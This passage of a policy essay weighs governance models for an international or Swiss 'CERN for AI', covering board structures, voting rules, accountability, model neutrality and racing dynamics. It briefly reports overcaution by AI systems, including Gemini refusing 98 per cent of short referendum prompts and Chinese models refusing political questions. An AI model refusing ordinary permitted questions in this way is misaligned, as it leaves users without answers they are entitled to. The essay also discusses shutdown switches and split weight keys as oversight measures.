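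When one of the three board members left, the other two had to agree on a replacement. finews.asia's *Tezos* reported that, according to Gevers's colleague, Gevers had rejected several candidates, some for their ties to the Breitmans and others for lacking a Swiss mentality. Supporters of Tezos, a technology meant to work without a central authority, began appealing to the Swiss president. The supervisor said only that Gevers needed to fill the seat soon, although it could have set a deadline or appointed someone itself under Swiss law (swissrights.ch's *SCC Art. 83d*).

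The dispute ended through outside pressure. In February 2018 Ryan Jesperson, an investor in the project, helped set up a rival organisation called T2 and planned to ask the supervisor for control of the funds. The Breitmans still owned the trademark, the web domain and the technology (finews.asia, *Tezos Ups Ante in Foundation Fight*), so Gevers controlled the funds but had nothing to spend them on. On 22 February Gevers and the other remaining founding member left the board, and Jesperson and a T2 colleague took their seats, according to Fortune (2018).

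An AI foundation could avoid some of this with a larger board, an outside body that fills any seat left empty for more than a few weeks, and ownership of its technology from the start. The law has also improved a little. Since 2024 the Civil Code, reproduced by Lawbrary, has explicitly let donors, founders, beneficiaries and board members complain to the supervisor. But a complaint is much weaker than a vote, and a frontier laboratory that lost five months to a quarrel could miss a generation of models.

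### A council of member states

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, has worked out the alternative in detail. Its plan, *Building CERN for AI*, would give governments control of the institution and experts an advisory role.

| Body | Who sits on it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Member Representative Board | One political representative per state, and perhaps one from the European Commission to break ties | Appoints and replaces the executive director, sets membership terms, approves major decisions on scaling and release |
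| Mission Alignment Board | Experts who propose their own successors, subject to the states' approval | Audits the institution, publishes part of the results, drafts a plan for adapting its governance |
| Scaling and Deployment Board | Independent experts whom the states appoint at staggered intervals | Advises on scaling and release, helps to write the safety rules, audits compliance with them |
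| Leadership | An executive director and four other directors | Runs the institution from day to day |

CFG argues, unusually, that politicians should be in charge because AI is already political. It says a board that only looked neutral would let governments exert influence covertly, whereas under open political control the public would at least know whom to blame. Under its proposal, each state's voting power would depend partly on how much it had invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority.

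The founders would be the EU and European Economic Area countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay less and join only lower-security work. Strategic decisions, including rules for expansion, could require supermajorities of both the full members and the founders, so that newcomers could not outvote the founders on the institution's mission. States could suspend a member's voting rights or expel it for sharing technology without permission or deliberately obstructing the mission. CFG cites Russia's veto at the United Nations as an example of what happens without such rules.

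CFG would use an EU legal form called a Joint Undertaking because it is faster than negotiating a treaty. EuroHPC, which took this form, started work ten months after it was proposed. The institution would therefore be established under EU law, whereas Fischer and Wenger favoured Switzerland partly because it is outside the EU.

The plan's top body, the Member Representative Board, would have no formal external oversight, and it would choose the members of both expert boards. If auditors found that governments had ignored their own safety rules, they would report this to those same governments. The auditors could publish part of their findings but could not stop the violations.

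### How to count the votes

At CERN each member state has one vote, although Germany alone pays about a fifth of the budget. The states that pay most accept this partly because a particle accelerator gives nobody a military or commercial advantage. They might be less willing to accept equal votes in an institution that develops frontier models, which could give such an advantage.

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, gave its largest member, the United States, a majority of the votes. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, presents it as a precedent. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up Intelsat in 1964. Members invested capital and received returns on it, but their votes depended on how much they used the system, which the founders first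 estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States received 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent.

The allies still had some influence. On fourteen important subjects, the United States needed support from members with a further 12.5 per cent of the votes, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. If members had not agreed after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent for some of these subjects, including budgets and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans alone could delay a launch but not block it. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously. In 1973 a permanent agreement capped the American share at 40 per cent.

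A small example shows how much these rules matter. Suppose five members, A to E, pay 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 per cent of the budget. Each can vote yes or no, so there are 32 possible combinations of votes.

| A motion needs | Who can pass it | Outcomes that pass it |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of the members | Any three | 16 of 32 |
| More than half of the money | A and B alone, among others | 14 of 32 |
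| Both | A with any two others, or all four others without A | 12 of 32 |
| Two thirds of the money | A and B with any other, or everyone except B | 8 of 32 |

If each member has one vote, C, D and E can commit the whole budget although they pay only 35 per cent of it. A and B can decide everything without the other three if votes are proportional to contributions, since together they pay 65 per cent. Requiring both majorities stops either group from acting alone, but fewer motions pass. A two-thirds rule for weighted votes gives A a veto, because the other four have only 60 per cent between them, so it protects small members less than it appears to. CFG's weighted supermajority would likewise give a veto to any state with more than a third of the weighted vote.

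A private foundation can use such rules too. The Global Fund, which began as a Swiss foundation, gives ten of its twenty voting seats to donors and ten to the countries and communities that receive its money, and a motion needs two thirds of each group to pass. An AI foundation could similarly give half of its seats to countries that use its models but cannot afford to pay for them.

MacAskill later sketched an "Intelsat for AGI" in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he describes as work in progress and expects to be wrong in its specifics. Votes would be proportional to shares in the project, with the United States holding 52 per cent and eight allies holding 15 per cent between them. Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and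 the agreement of two thirds of the founders. If every share carried a vote, the United States and all eight allies would together have 67 per cent, just over the two-thirds threshold for votes. But companies could buy non-voting shares, so in practice the United States might need fewer allies.

MacAskill gives the United States this much power because he thinks it would not join otherwise. The history of Intelsat supports that judgement, since the Americans could have built the network alone but chose partners on terms they liked. But some people want a foundation because the US government cut off foreign users in June 2026, and the plan is of little use to them because it would put the same government in charge.

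### Release, military use and stopping a training run

MacAskill counts releasing weights and deploying a model among the major decisions. CFG would have member states approve significant releases, under a policy that gets stricter as models become more dangerous. The institution would at first publish its models openly. It would license riskier ones to vetted companies and run the most dangerous ones only on its own computers. If governments agree in advance on the thresholds between these levels, they don't have to negotiate every release, though they may still argue about whether a model has crossed one.

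If a council deadlocks over releasing a model, the model stays private, which is the cautious result. But if it deadlocks over stopping a training run, the run continues. The statutes could reverse this by requiring a vote to continue the run at set points, so that a deadlock would stop it.

CFG's council would receive quarterly reports, so it could not handle an emergency that develops overnight. Someone on site needs the power to halt the run at once, and it makes sense to leave the decision to restart with the council. MacAskill's sketch goes further and gives the leaders of every founding member access to switches that shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, two thirds of whom would have to agree to unlock them. He is guarding against an American seizure, because half of the computing would be in the United States. But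 a government that could use the switch alone could also threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute over trade or defence.

A council would find it harder than a foundation to ban military use. A founder can forbid it in the deed, and Swiss law would then make the ban difficult to remove. CERN's convention also keeps the laboratory out of military work, but its members gave up little by agreeing. The members of an AI council would have armies that could use the model. Either institution would also need someone to interpret the ban, because a model that finds flaws in software can help to protect a hospital or to attack a power station. A foundation's board would do this, but in a council the decision would fall to the governments that wanted to use the model.

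### Donors, suppliers and hosts

A donor can steer an institution without a seat on the board by threatening not to renew next year's grant. Long commitments reduce this pressure, and CFG recommends following CERN, whose members commit for at least seven years. Capping each funder's share also helps, but it reduces funding. In the five-member example, a cap of 20 per cent would cut the budget by a quarter unless new members joined.

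The influence of chip suppliers is harder to limit, because a frontier laboratory needs their chips. CFG would restrict companies to an advisory role, but it also expects data-centre providers to contribute from the start, and would let other companies pay for particular research programmes in return for some of the rights to the results. Even as an adviser, a supplier would have influence over an executive director who depends on it for the next delivery of chips. Publishing every contract, and barring people with a financial stake in a supplier from voting on purchases, would at least make that influence visible.

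CFG warns that member states with a say over individual programmes would favour their own industries. It recommends dividing authority as the European Space Agency does, with a council that sets strategy and a director general who runs operations. The agency is a mixed example, because its members expect contracts for their industries roughly in proportion to what they pay. Intelsat's early rules handled this better. Members could expect contracts in proportion to their investment only if their companies were competitive on price and quality.

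A host country controls the building permits, the electricity supply and, if the institution is an ordinary foundation, the authority that supervises it. Spreading the work over several countries limits this power. *CERN for AI*, an earlier CFG report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, proposed one site for the staff and one to five others for computing, so that no host would control everything. But the institution would then have to satisfy several governments, any of which could cause trouble.

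### ITER and the cost of consensus

Critics of shared control often cite ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. The EU, with Britain and Switzerland, has paid almost half of the construction costs, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER delays revision of project's timeline*, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States have split the rest equally. Construction began in 2010, and ITER originally planned to produce its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, in 2018. In 2016 the members moved the date to 2025. ITER has since dropped that target and plans to start research in 2034 and use full fusion fuel in 2039. Physics World reported that the latest delay would cost an extra €5 billion.

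The explanations are mostly technical. In early 2022 the French nuclear regulator briefly halted assembly over concerns about radiation shielding. Nuclear Engineering International describes defects in the machine and a costly decision to line the reactor with tungsten instead of beryllium. ITER's director general, Pietro Barabaschi, admitted that the planning had been "too optimistic", according to Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*. None of these accounts lists voting rules as a cause, so ITER is weaker evidence against consensus than critics suggest.

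Its structure did make problems harder to fix. Physics World reported that when managers asked for five more years and €4.6 billion in 2016, the members granted the time but said they were unlikely to find the money. Governments can easily agree on a delay because none of them has to pay for it that year. Members also contribute finished parts for much of the machine instead of cash, which obscures the total cost and makes it hard to change suppliers. An AI laboratory whose members donated incompatible data centres would have the same problems, and even a one-year delay would be too long for it.

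Intelsat worked much faster. Its founders signed their agreement two years after the US Congress passed the law behind it, launched a satellite eight months later and had global coverage by 1969. Forethought attributes the speed of the negotiations to American urgency, a small group of parties and a decision to postpone the hardest arguments. Having a single American company, COMSAT, manage the system probably also helped. A shared institution can therefore move quickly if one member dominates or one manager has real authority. A foundation that wants no dominant member has to rely on its executive director, and its council has to let the director run it without interference between meetings.

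### Insulation from voters

Protecting an institution from politicians also protects it from the voters who elect them. A self-appointing board could decide who may use a very powerful model, what the model will refuse to do and when it is safe enough to release. Voters could not remove the board, and a Swiss supervisor would have no authority to judge whether its decisions were wise. Under a host-state agreement, most courts would have no power over it either. A critic would see this as government by a small group of well-meaning but unelected experts, and would argue that moving them to a neutral country only makes them harder to hold to account.

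Supporters can reply that democracies often put decisions out of politicians' reach, for example by making central banks independent. But a central bank has a much narrower task, and a parliament sets its goals and can change them. A foundation's purpose is set by its founder, and Swiss law deliberately makes it hard to change. Supporters can also argue that the boards of today's AI companies are no more democratic than a foundation's. This is true and a good reply to anyone who prefers those companies, but it doesn't answer someone who wants elected governments to decide.

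A council of states would be more accountable in principle, since voters can punish their government for its decisions on the council. In practice this accountability is weak, because few elections will be decided by what a delegate did at a laboratory abroad. People in countries outside the council would have no way to hold it accountable, although the models would affect them too.

Both kinds of institution could become more accountable, most simply by publishing their decisions with the reasons and a record of who voted how. CFG recommends public safety assessments, protection for whistleblowers and disclosure of what models can do, even during training. It also warns that public bodies tend to account for every small expense but leave big strategic choices unexplained. Publication matters most for the institution's most dangerous capabilities, but the institution will have good reasons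 to keep those secret.

Outside auditors can examine what the public cannot see. They need access to the models and the authority to publish their conclusions, and someone other than the board must choose and pay them. National AI safety institutes could do this work for a foundation. They would be less independent as auditors of a council, since they belong to the governments that sit on it.

Citizens' assemblies are groups of ordinary people, chosen by lot, who hear from experts and deliberate. An Irish assembly recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. A French assembly on climate policy had less influence, as the government weakened or dropped many of its 149 proposals. An AI institution could put broad questions to an assembly, such as whether to accept military customers, and require the board to publicly explain any refusal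 to follow its advice. An assembly would be too slow to decide whether to stop a training run. It would also need members from many countries to represent the people the models affect.

Limited terms for board members are easy to write into the foundation's deed and stop one group from holding power for decades. But if departing members choose their replacements, the board may keep the same outlook for just as long. Letting outside bodies such as universities, courts or international organisations fill some of the seats would help more.

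These measures would let the public see what the institution does and would make bad decisions more embarrassing, but a majority of voters still could not overrule it. Anyone who thinks elected governments must have the final say on such a technology should prefer the council and accept that governments will sometimes use the institution for their own ends.

### Starting with private money

Philanthropists could start the institution and hand it over to governments later. A foundation can begin within months, hire staff and show that the idea works while diplomats are still negotiating. Governments would then join an existing institution, and the objection that it lacks democratic accountability would apply only until the handover.

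Gavi took a similar route. The Gates Foundation pledged $750 million to launch it in 1999, and governments have since become its main funders. But the Gates Foundation still has a seat on the board, so it never fully handed over control. On a smaller scale, the canton of Geneva and the private Hans Wilsdorf Foundation each put CHF 25 million into a foundation in 2025 to help the city's international organisations after the United States cut its aid. Neri-Castracane and colleagues note that this foundation has a limited life, which shows that a founder can plan for an institution's end from the beginning.

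An AI foundation would have to set the terms of its handover in its deed, because it could not count on changing its purpose later. The deed would need a handover date, a description of the body that takes over, and a rule for what happens if governments never create that body. The handover would have to include the model weights, staff contracts, chip orders and trademarks as well as the money, or the new owners could end up in Gevers's position.

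Interim arrangements tend to last. Intelsat's ran for more than eight years, and according to Forethought, American negotiators tried to prolong them while the US technological lead was greatest. They were willing to give up influence later because they expected the important choices to come early. MacAskill's draft treaty for AGI is also interim, with a permanent agreement due within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever comes first. By then, the people who first governed the institution might already have made its most important decisions, including training and releasing its most consequential models.

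## Whether its models could be secular and politically neutral

Whoever runs the institution will have to decide how its models answer questions users disagree about, such as abortion, the status of Taiwan or whether God exists. Supporters hope that a body with no shareholders and no single national sponsor could handle these questions neutrally. How neutral it could be depends on where a model's values come from.

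### How values enter a model

A model's opinions come first from its training text. Engineers choose which websites, books and languages to include, and some of that text reflects a government's point of view. Developers then shape the model more deliberately by choosing the people or models that rate its answers during further training, and by deciding what it should refuse to discuss. Many also write down principles for it.

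The later steps have their own political effects. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), by the independent researcher Joel Barmettler, reviews earlier work suggesting that models start near the political centre and move left when developers train them to follow instructions. Refusal rules can also work erratically. When Barmettler asked models to vote on Swiss referendums, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 per cent of the time when given a short German summary, but only 13 per cent when given the full official text.

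A non-profit form and a new country would change different things at each step.

| Where values enter | What a non-profit form could change | What a new country could change |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | It could pay for text in languages with few customers | Copyright and privacy law, but not what is on the web |
| Written principles | The authors would not have to please paying customers | The authors' political culture and the local law on content |
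| Ratings | It could recruit raters from many countries, at a higher cost | Little, since developers can hire raters or borrow ratings from anywhere |
| Refusals | Less fear of losing customers, though donors can take offence too | The law on speech, such as bans on Holocaust denial |

### Do models reflect their makers?

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. The researchers asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported, using a request an ordinary user might make ("Tell me about" the person). They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to rate the writer's probable opinion of the person, from very negative to very positive. They averaged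 the scores for each of 61 political tags, such as support for the European Union or criticism of China.

The answers varied with both the language and the model's country of origin. American models answering in English were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese, which were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with progressive causes than xAI's Grok was, and Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to the United States and Europe than Baidu's model was.

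One of the outliers was Teuken, a small model that the German project OpenGPT-X designed to reflect European values better than English-centred models do. Its answers in French and Spanish were among the most progressive of all. This public-interest project had produced a model whose values differed from those of the commercial models but were not more neutral.

Barmettler's results seem to point the other way. He gave 66 models from five countries the questionnaire Swiss voters use to compare candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models clustered to the left of parliament's centre, and their country of origin made no detectable difference. He then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real referendums, but excluded Gemini from the analysis because it refused so often. On these votes, most of the other eight agreed more with centrist parties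 than with the left. Grok voted yes only three times and rejected progressive and conservative proposals at about the same rate. Some models also changed their vote with the language. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages on 98 per cent of the votes, but the model from the French company Mistral did so on only half.

Both studies can be right because they covered different subjects. Barmettler asked about Swiss domestic policy, and the Chinese government has no reason to care how a model answers questions about the Swiss minimum wage. Buyl and colleagues asked about people whom governments celebrate or imprison. A foundation's model could give moderate answers about pensions and still favor one side on Hong Kong. Buyl and colleagues did not try to establish what caused the differences they found, so their study cannot show how much a change of country would help.

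Later work has found that state-controlled news in training text is one cause of political bias in models, and moving to another country would not remove it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language part. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24 per cent for some search terms. They then trained a small Llama model further on state-scripted articles. After 6,400 examples, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Training on other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect.

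A laboratory in Geneva would download the same web pages as one in California. It could filter out propaganda, but blocking known government and news sites would miss most of it, because only 12 per cent of the documents that matched propaganda came from those sites. Filtering is also a political decision. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers removed Russian state propaganda from its training text. They had good reason to, since a network of pro-Russian websites had published 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to influence AI models more than human readers. But a foundation that wanted Russia as a member would have to defend that filter to the Russian government.

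Filtering out state media does the most harm in languages with little text online. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media make up 17.8 per cent of the web text in Uyghur, the language of a minority that China has detained in large numbers. Without this text, a developer loses much of what it needs to serve Uyghur speakers, but keeping it means training the model partly on the Chinese government's account of them.

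### What governments demand

Some governments also tell developers directly what a model should say. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order cites real failures, including an image model that changed the race of historical figures. But the only ideology it names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which it says includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Americans disagree about how far these concepts describe reality, so a developer that trained its model to dismiss them would be taking a side.

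The order is milder than its title suggests, because it tells officials to let suppliers meet the neutrality principle by disclosing any ideological judgements, for instance in the standing instructions they give a model. Guidance from OMB, the White House budget office, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to write the principles into their purchasing rules, and told them to let staff report answers that break the principles. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the guidance bans no particular model and exempts those that agencies acquire under free, open-source licences. A foundation that released its models under such licences would probably be exempt.

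China's rules go much further. Since August 2023, generative AI services have had to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Before releasing a public service that could influence opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register the service. Companies had registered 611 services by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

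In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, three of the four Chinese models refused between 32 and 60 per cent of the time. The fourth, a version of ChatGLM released before the rules took effect, refused 10 per cent of the time. No foreign model refused more than 3 per cent of the time. One Chinese model identified Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive questions, which suggests that the rules matter and not just the training text, though Pan and Xu caution that their study cannot prove this.

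A haven helps here because a laboratory in Switzerland does not need Beijing's approval to release a model. But if it offered a chatbot to the public in China, Chinese rules would require it to censor the chatbot or withdraw it. The American order likewise applies to anyone who sells to the US government, wherever they are based. A foundation can therefore ignore either government's rules only if it gives up those users.

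### A worked example: the Swiss AI Charter

The developers of Switzerland's public model, Apertus, have already written a charter of its values. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) prints all eleven articles in full. Much of the charter would suit a chatbot anywhere. For example, the model should be accurate, admit uncertainty, refuse to help with violence and never claim to be human.

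Other parts come from Swiss political life. Under the article on collective decision-making, the model should build consensus instead of promoting "winner-take-all outcomes", prefer local and decentralised solutions, and encourage careful steps over "abrupt or radical shifts". These habits are sensible in a country where four parties share the government and citizens vote on laws several times a year, but they suit other situations less well. If someone living under a dictatorship asks whether to join a general strike, a preference for gradual change favours the people in power.

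Under the charter, the model should also distinguish defending fundamental rights from taking "contested partisan positions". In many disputes, including the one over abortion, the two sides disagree about which rights are fundamental.

The team trained these values into the model in four steps:

1. **Sorting the questions.** Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, picked out questions whose answers depend on ideology. With additions from other collections, this gave 72,698 controversial questions and 380,537 others. Its choices matched human labels 73 per cent of the time. The human labellers were themselves unanimous on only 52 per cent of a test set.
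2. **Writing answers.** Five Llama and Qwen models answered the controversial questions while playing various characters, one of them based on the charter. An early version of Apertus wrote ten more answers to each question.
3. **Scoring them.** Qwen3-32B received the whole charter and rated each answer from 1 to 9. The team averaged the possible ratings by their probability. If the judge gave a 60 per cent chance to a 7 and 40 per cent to an 8, the score was 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.4. The judge then compared the top five answers in pairs.
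4. **Training on the ranking.** The reward for an answer was the share of Apertus's own ten answers that scored no higher. An answer that equalled or beat eight of them earned 0.8. Training made answers with high rewards more likely, while a penalty kept the model from changing too much at once.

A Chinese company's model therefore determined which questions counted as controversial and scored how well answers fitted Swiss values. There is no evidence that this pushed Apertus towards Beijing's views. The team tested the judge by having Qwen write steadily worse versions of a good answer and checking that the scores fell. This shows that the judge gives bad answers lower scores, but its scores could still be biased on questions about Taiwan.

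The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents to see whether the public agreed with the charter, and about 88 per cent of them passed an attention check. Among those with an opinion, an average of 97.3 per cent thought chatbots should follow each article. Hernández-Cano and colleagues took this as a sign that the charter captures shared Swiss values. The result is limited evidence of that, because few people would oppose clear answers or preventing harm, and respondents did not have to apply the articles to a real dispute. They also ranked collective decision-making, probably the most Swiss of the articles, near the bottom in importance.

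The team surveyed nobody abroad, although it had trained Apertus on text in more than 1,800 languages. A national project can reasonably start with its own residents, and the Swiss AI Initiative plans to open the charter to wider consultation. An international foundation would need to consult people internationally from the start. It should copy the Swiss team's openness, which lets anyone read the charter and, if they dislike it, download the model and train it differently.

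### A secular institution and a secular model

The charter does not mention religion, although it is meant to reflect the values of the Swiss constitution, which opens with the words "In the name of Almighty God!" Leaving religion out is only one way to be secular.

The case for a secular institution is that it imposes no creed. It can employ people of any faith or none, and no religious authority can veto its decisions. It also has to justify those decisions with reasons that people can weigh without sharing a religion. The philosopher John Rawls defended a similar standard for citizens who argue about basic laws. If the institution's members included France, India and Indonesia, they would find it hard to agree on any other basis.

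One objection is that secularism is itself a position. Under Rawls's standard, believers have to translate their convictions into other terms, while atheists can mostly speak as they normally do. Jürgen Habermas, a secular philosopher, thought this burden unequal and wanted non-believers to share the work of translation. Secularism also means different things in different countries. France bans headscarves for pupils in state schools in the name of secularism, whereas India's secular constitution has coexisted with separate family laws for different religions.

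Another objection is that most people are religious. Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025) estimates that 75.8 per cent of the world's population identified with a religion in 2020. Of the 1.9 billion people who did not, 1.3 billion lived in China, so only about one person in ten elsewhere had no religion. Pew also found that richer countries tend to be less religious, so the countries most likely to fund and staff a foundation would be unrepresentative of its users.

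These figures are an argument against a model that answers only in secular terms, but they do not show that believers want a religious laboratory. Many believers prefer secular public bodies because these protect them from other people's religions, and a secular institution does not have to build a model that answers only in secular terms. If a Muslim with diabetes asked whether to fast during Ramadan, a strictly secular model would explain only the medical risk. A secular institution could train its model to add that Islamic law exempts people whom fasting would harm, and to suggest asking a doctor and an imam. The model can reason within a tradition at the user's request without asserting that the tradition is true.

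Religious bodies have mostly asked developers for things that a secular foundation could accept. In January 2025 the Vatican's document *Antiqua et nova* insisted on human responsibility for what AI does, warned against presenting it as a person, and raised concerns about the power of a few companies. That May, the American evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez urged President Trump to support useful AI tools but not autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody can control. Later in 2025 Gerrit Gong, a senior leader of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, called for AI to portray faiths accurately and respectfully. In January 2026 Pope Leo XIV asked developers to be open about the design principles behind their models. None of these appeals was for a general-purpose model that professes a creed.

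Describing beliefs accurately and respectfully does not resolve every case. The Swiss charter puts human safety above "abstract or theoretical considerations", but a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion does not regard obedience to God as abstract. The charter's article on autonomy would support respecting the refusal, but its article on harm would support arguing against it. The developers have to decide which article should prevail, and a secular charter gives them no neutral way to do so.

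### One set of values or several

Buyl and colleagues doubt that anyone can define neutrality without relying on a culture or ideology, and warn that governments could abuse rules that demand it. They prefer to have many models with different values, and want developers to disclose the choices behind their models. They draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who argued that a healthy democracy lets opposing views compete openly.

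A foundation could support this without paying for many frontier models. It could train one raw model, by far the most expensive step, and help universities, countries or religious communities adapt it. But all the versions would inherit the slant of the same training text. Having more developers does not guarantee more points of view either. Dozens of models from competing companies gave very similar answers to Barmettler's questionnaire.

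The foundation could instead let each user choose the model's values. The American order leaves room for this, since it allows ideological judgements that the user asks for. Letting users choose is probably the best way to handle religion, because someone who wants a Catholic or a Buddhist answer can have one without affecting anybody else. It works less well in politics, where people may choose a model that never challenges them. Many users will leave the settings alone, so the developers' default would still matter a great deal. No user should be able to switch off the model's refusal to help with biological weapons.

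Public consultation could help set the default and the fixed limits. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a model on the statements that won support across different groups of opinion. This model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own principles and performed about as well, but the two had similar political leanings. Selecting for broad support also left out the most divisive questions, on which a foundation would most need guidance.

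A worldwide consultation would raise a harder problem, because majorities in many countries disapprove of homosexuality and some support punishing blasphemy. If the foundation followed these majorities, its models could endanger the people who most need a private source of advice. Overruling the majorities would mean applying a liberal view of rights that much of the world does not share. Protecting the people at risk is the better choice, but the foundation should say openly that its models are not neutral on these questions.

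## Whether another developer would make AI safer

A foundation could make the world more dangerous if it pushed other developers to move faster, even if its own models were fair about subjects such as Taiwan and abortion. Its supporters expect it to make AI safer. They argue that a laboratory without investors has less need to hurry, so it can test its models for longer. They also expect its example to show that careful development is possible and to put pressure on companies to copy it. Since no company or great power would own the foundation, they think rivals might come to trust it enough to pool their most dangerous work there.

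Investors are only one cause of hurry. In a June 2026 conversation published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories. A month later he blamed both geopolitical and commercial rivalry, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight*. A foundation would have no shareholders, but it would still have funders who want results before the next budget and researchers who want to be first.

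Extra time for testing helps most when a developer is ahead. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls* (Arel, 2026) describes a common hope among people worried about AI that a safety-minded laboratory will gain a real lead and use it for safety work. Arel, who labels the post low-confidence, thought that Anthropic had such a lead in June 2026, that it might last only months, and that the US export order was eroding it. A foundation in fifth place would have no lead, so if it held back a model for six months of tests, people would use other developers' models in the meantime.

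The evidence is better that a developer can influence others by example. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within about eight months. But Anthropic was a competitor they took seriously, and it is doubtful that they would have copied a charity whose models were two years behind. A weaker developer can still influence regulators, because it is harder for companies to call a precaution impossible once another developer has taken it. Apertus set a small example of this kind when its developers retroactively honoured website owners' opt-outs.

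### Adding a laboratory or merging the existing ones

People use "CERN for AI" for two different proposals. One would add a new developer alongside the existing companies, and the other would merge frontier work into a single body. The hope that rivals will pool their work belongs to the second proposal, while the rest of the argument belongs to the first.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) uses a simple model to show why the difference matters. Each team has a capability *x* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *x* − *s* finishes first. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

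Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and that each regards losing as no better than a disaster. The team in second place has nothing to lose by dropping its precautions, so the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level, *s*, is no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.3, it sets *s* at 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If a new laboratory enters 0.1 behind the leader, the leader has to cut *s* to 0.1, and the chance rises to 90 per cent. If the newcomer enters 0.5 behind, the chance stays at 70 per cent.

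Real developers are less reckless than those in the example, and teams in the model also take more care when they would rather lose than cause a disaster. The example also assumes that the newcomer would take too little care. A foundation would put less pressure on the leader if it kept to its charter and the leader expected it to. But its published methods and departing staff could still help less careful developers catch up. A new laboratory gains influence by approaching the frontier, but doing so also speeds up the race.

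OpenAI's history fits the concern that a new developer would speed up the AI race. Within five months of ChatGPT's release, Google had merged its two main AI laboratories to speed up its own work. A safer competitor might have a different effect, but nobody has yet shown how to enter the race without speeding it up.

An alternative to adding another developer is to merge the existing ones, which would remove the rivalry between them. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he had long dreamed of "an international CERN equivalent for AI", in which the best researchers would take the final steps towards AGI together, with help from philosophers, economists and social scientists. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes his answer at length. He said he would support a pause if every other developer agreed to one, but he thought it useless "unless the whole world agrees", at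 least on minimum standards. Brundage also wants to merge frontier projects into a single, highly secure and transparent one.

Such a body would need the consent of the United States and China, because both governments would have to stop their companies from continuing on their own. Switzerland could offer a site but could not give that consent.

Sastry and colleagues suggest that rivals could build up a shared project gradually, with each state raising its investment as the others raised theirs and holding back if something worried it. The more a state put in, the less likely it would be to have a second project of the same size hidden at home. The logic is sound, but it applies only once the shared project takes up a large part of each country's computing power. Single companies are committing hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, so a government could join with a few billion and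 give up nothing.

Governments might consent if they decided that racing was a mistake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a race raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and makes technical safety research less likely to succeed. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. If they are right, both powers would gain by cooperating. Each would still need to know that the other was complying, so many people would start with inspections and set up the laboratory later.

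### Red lines and inspectors

Some safety advocates consider a "CERN for AI" a distraction. The main obstacle to safety, they say, is a lack of enforcement and political will, which more research does little to fix. They argue that a new laboratory trying to catch up is politically realistic but would do little for safety, and that a merger combined with a pause would help but is very unlikely to happen. They therefore want campaigners to ask openly for red lines, meaning binding international limits on what developers may build or do, to be followed by an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

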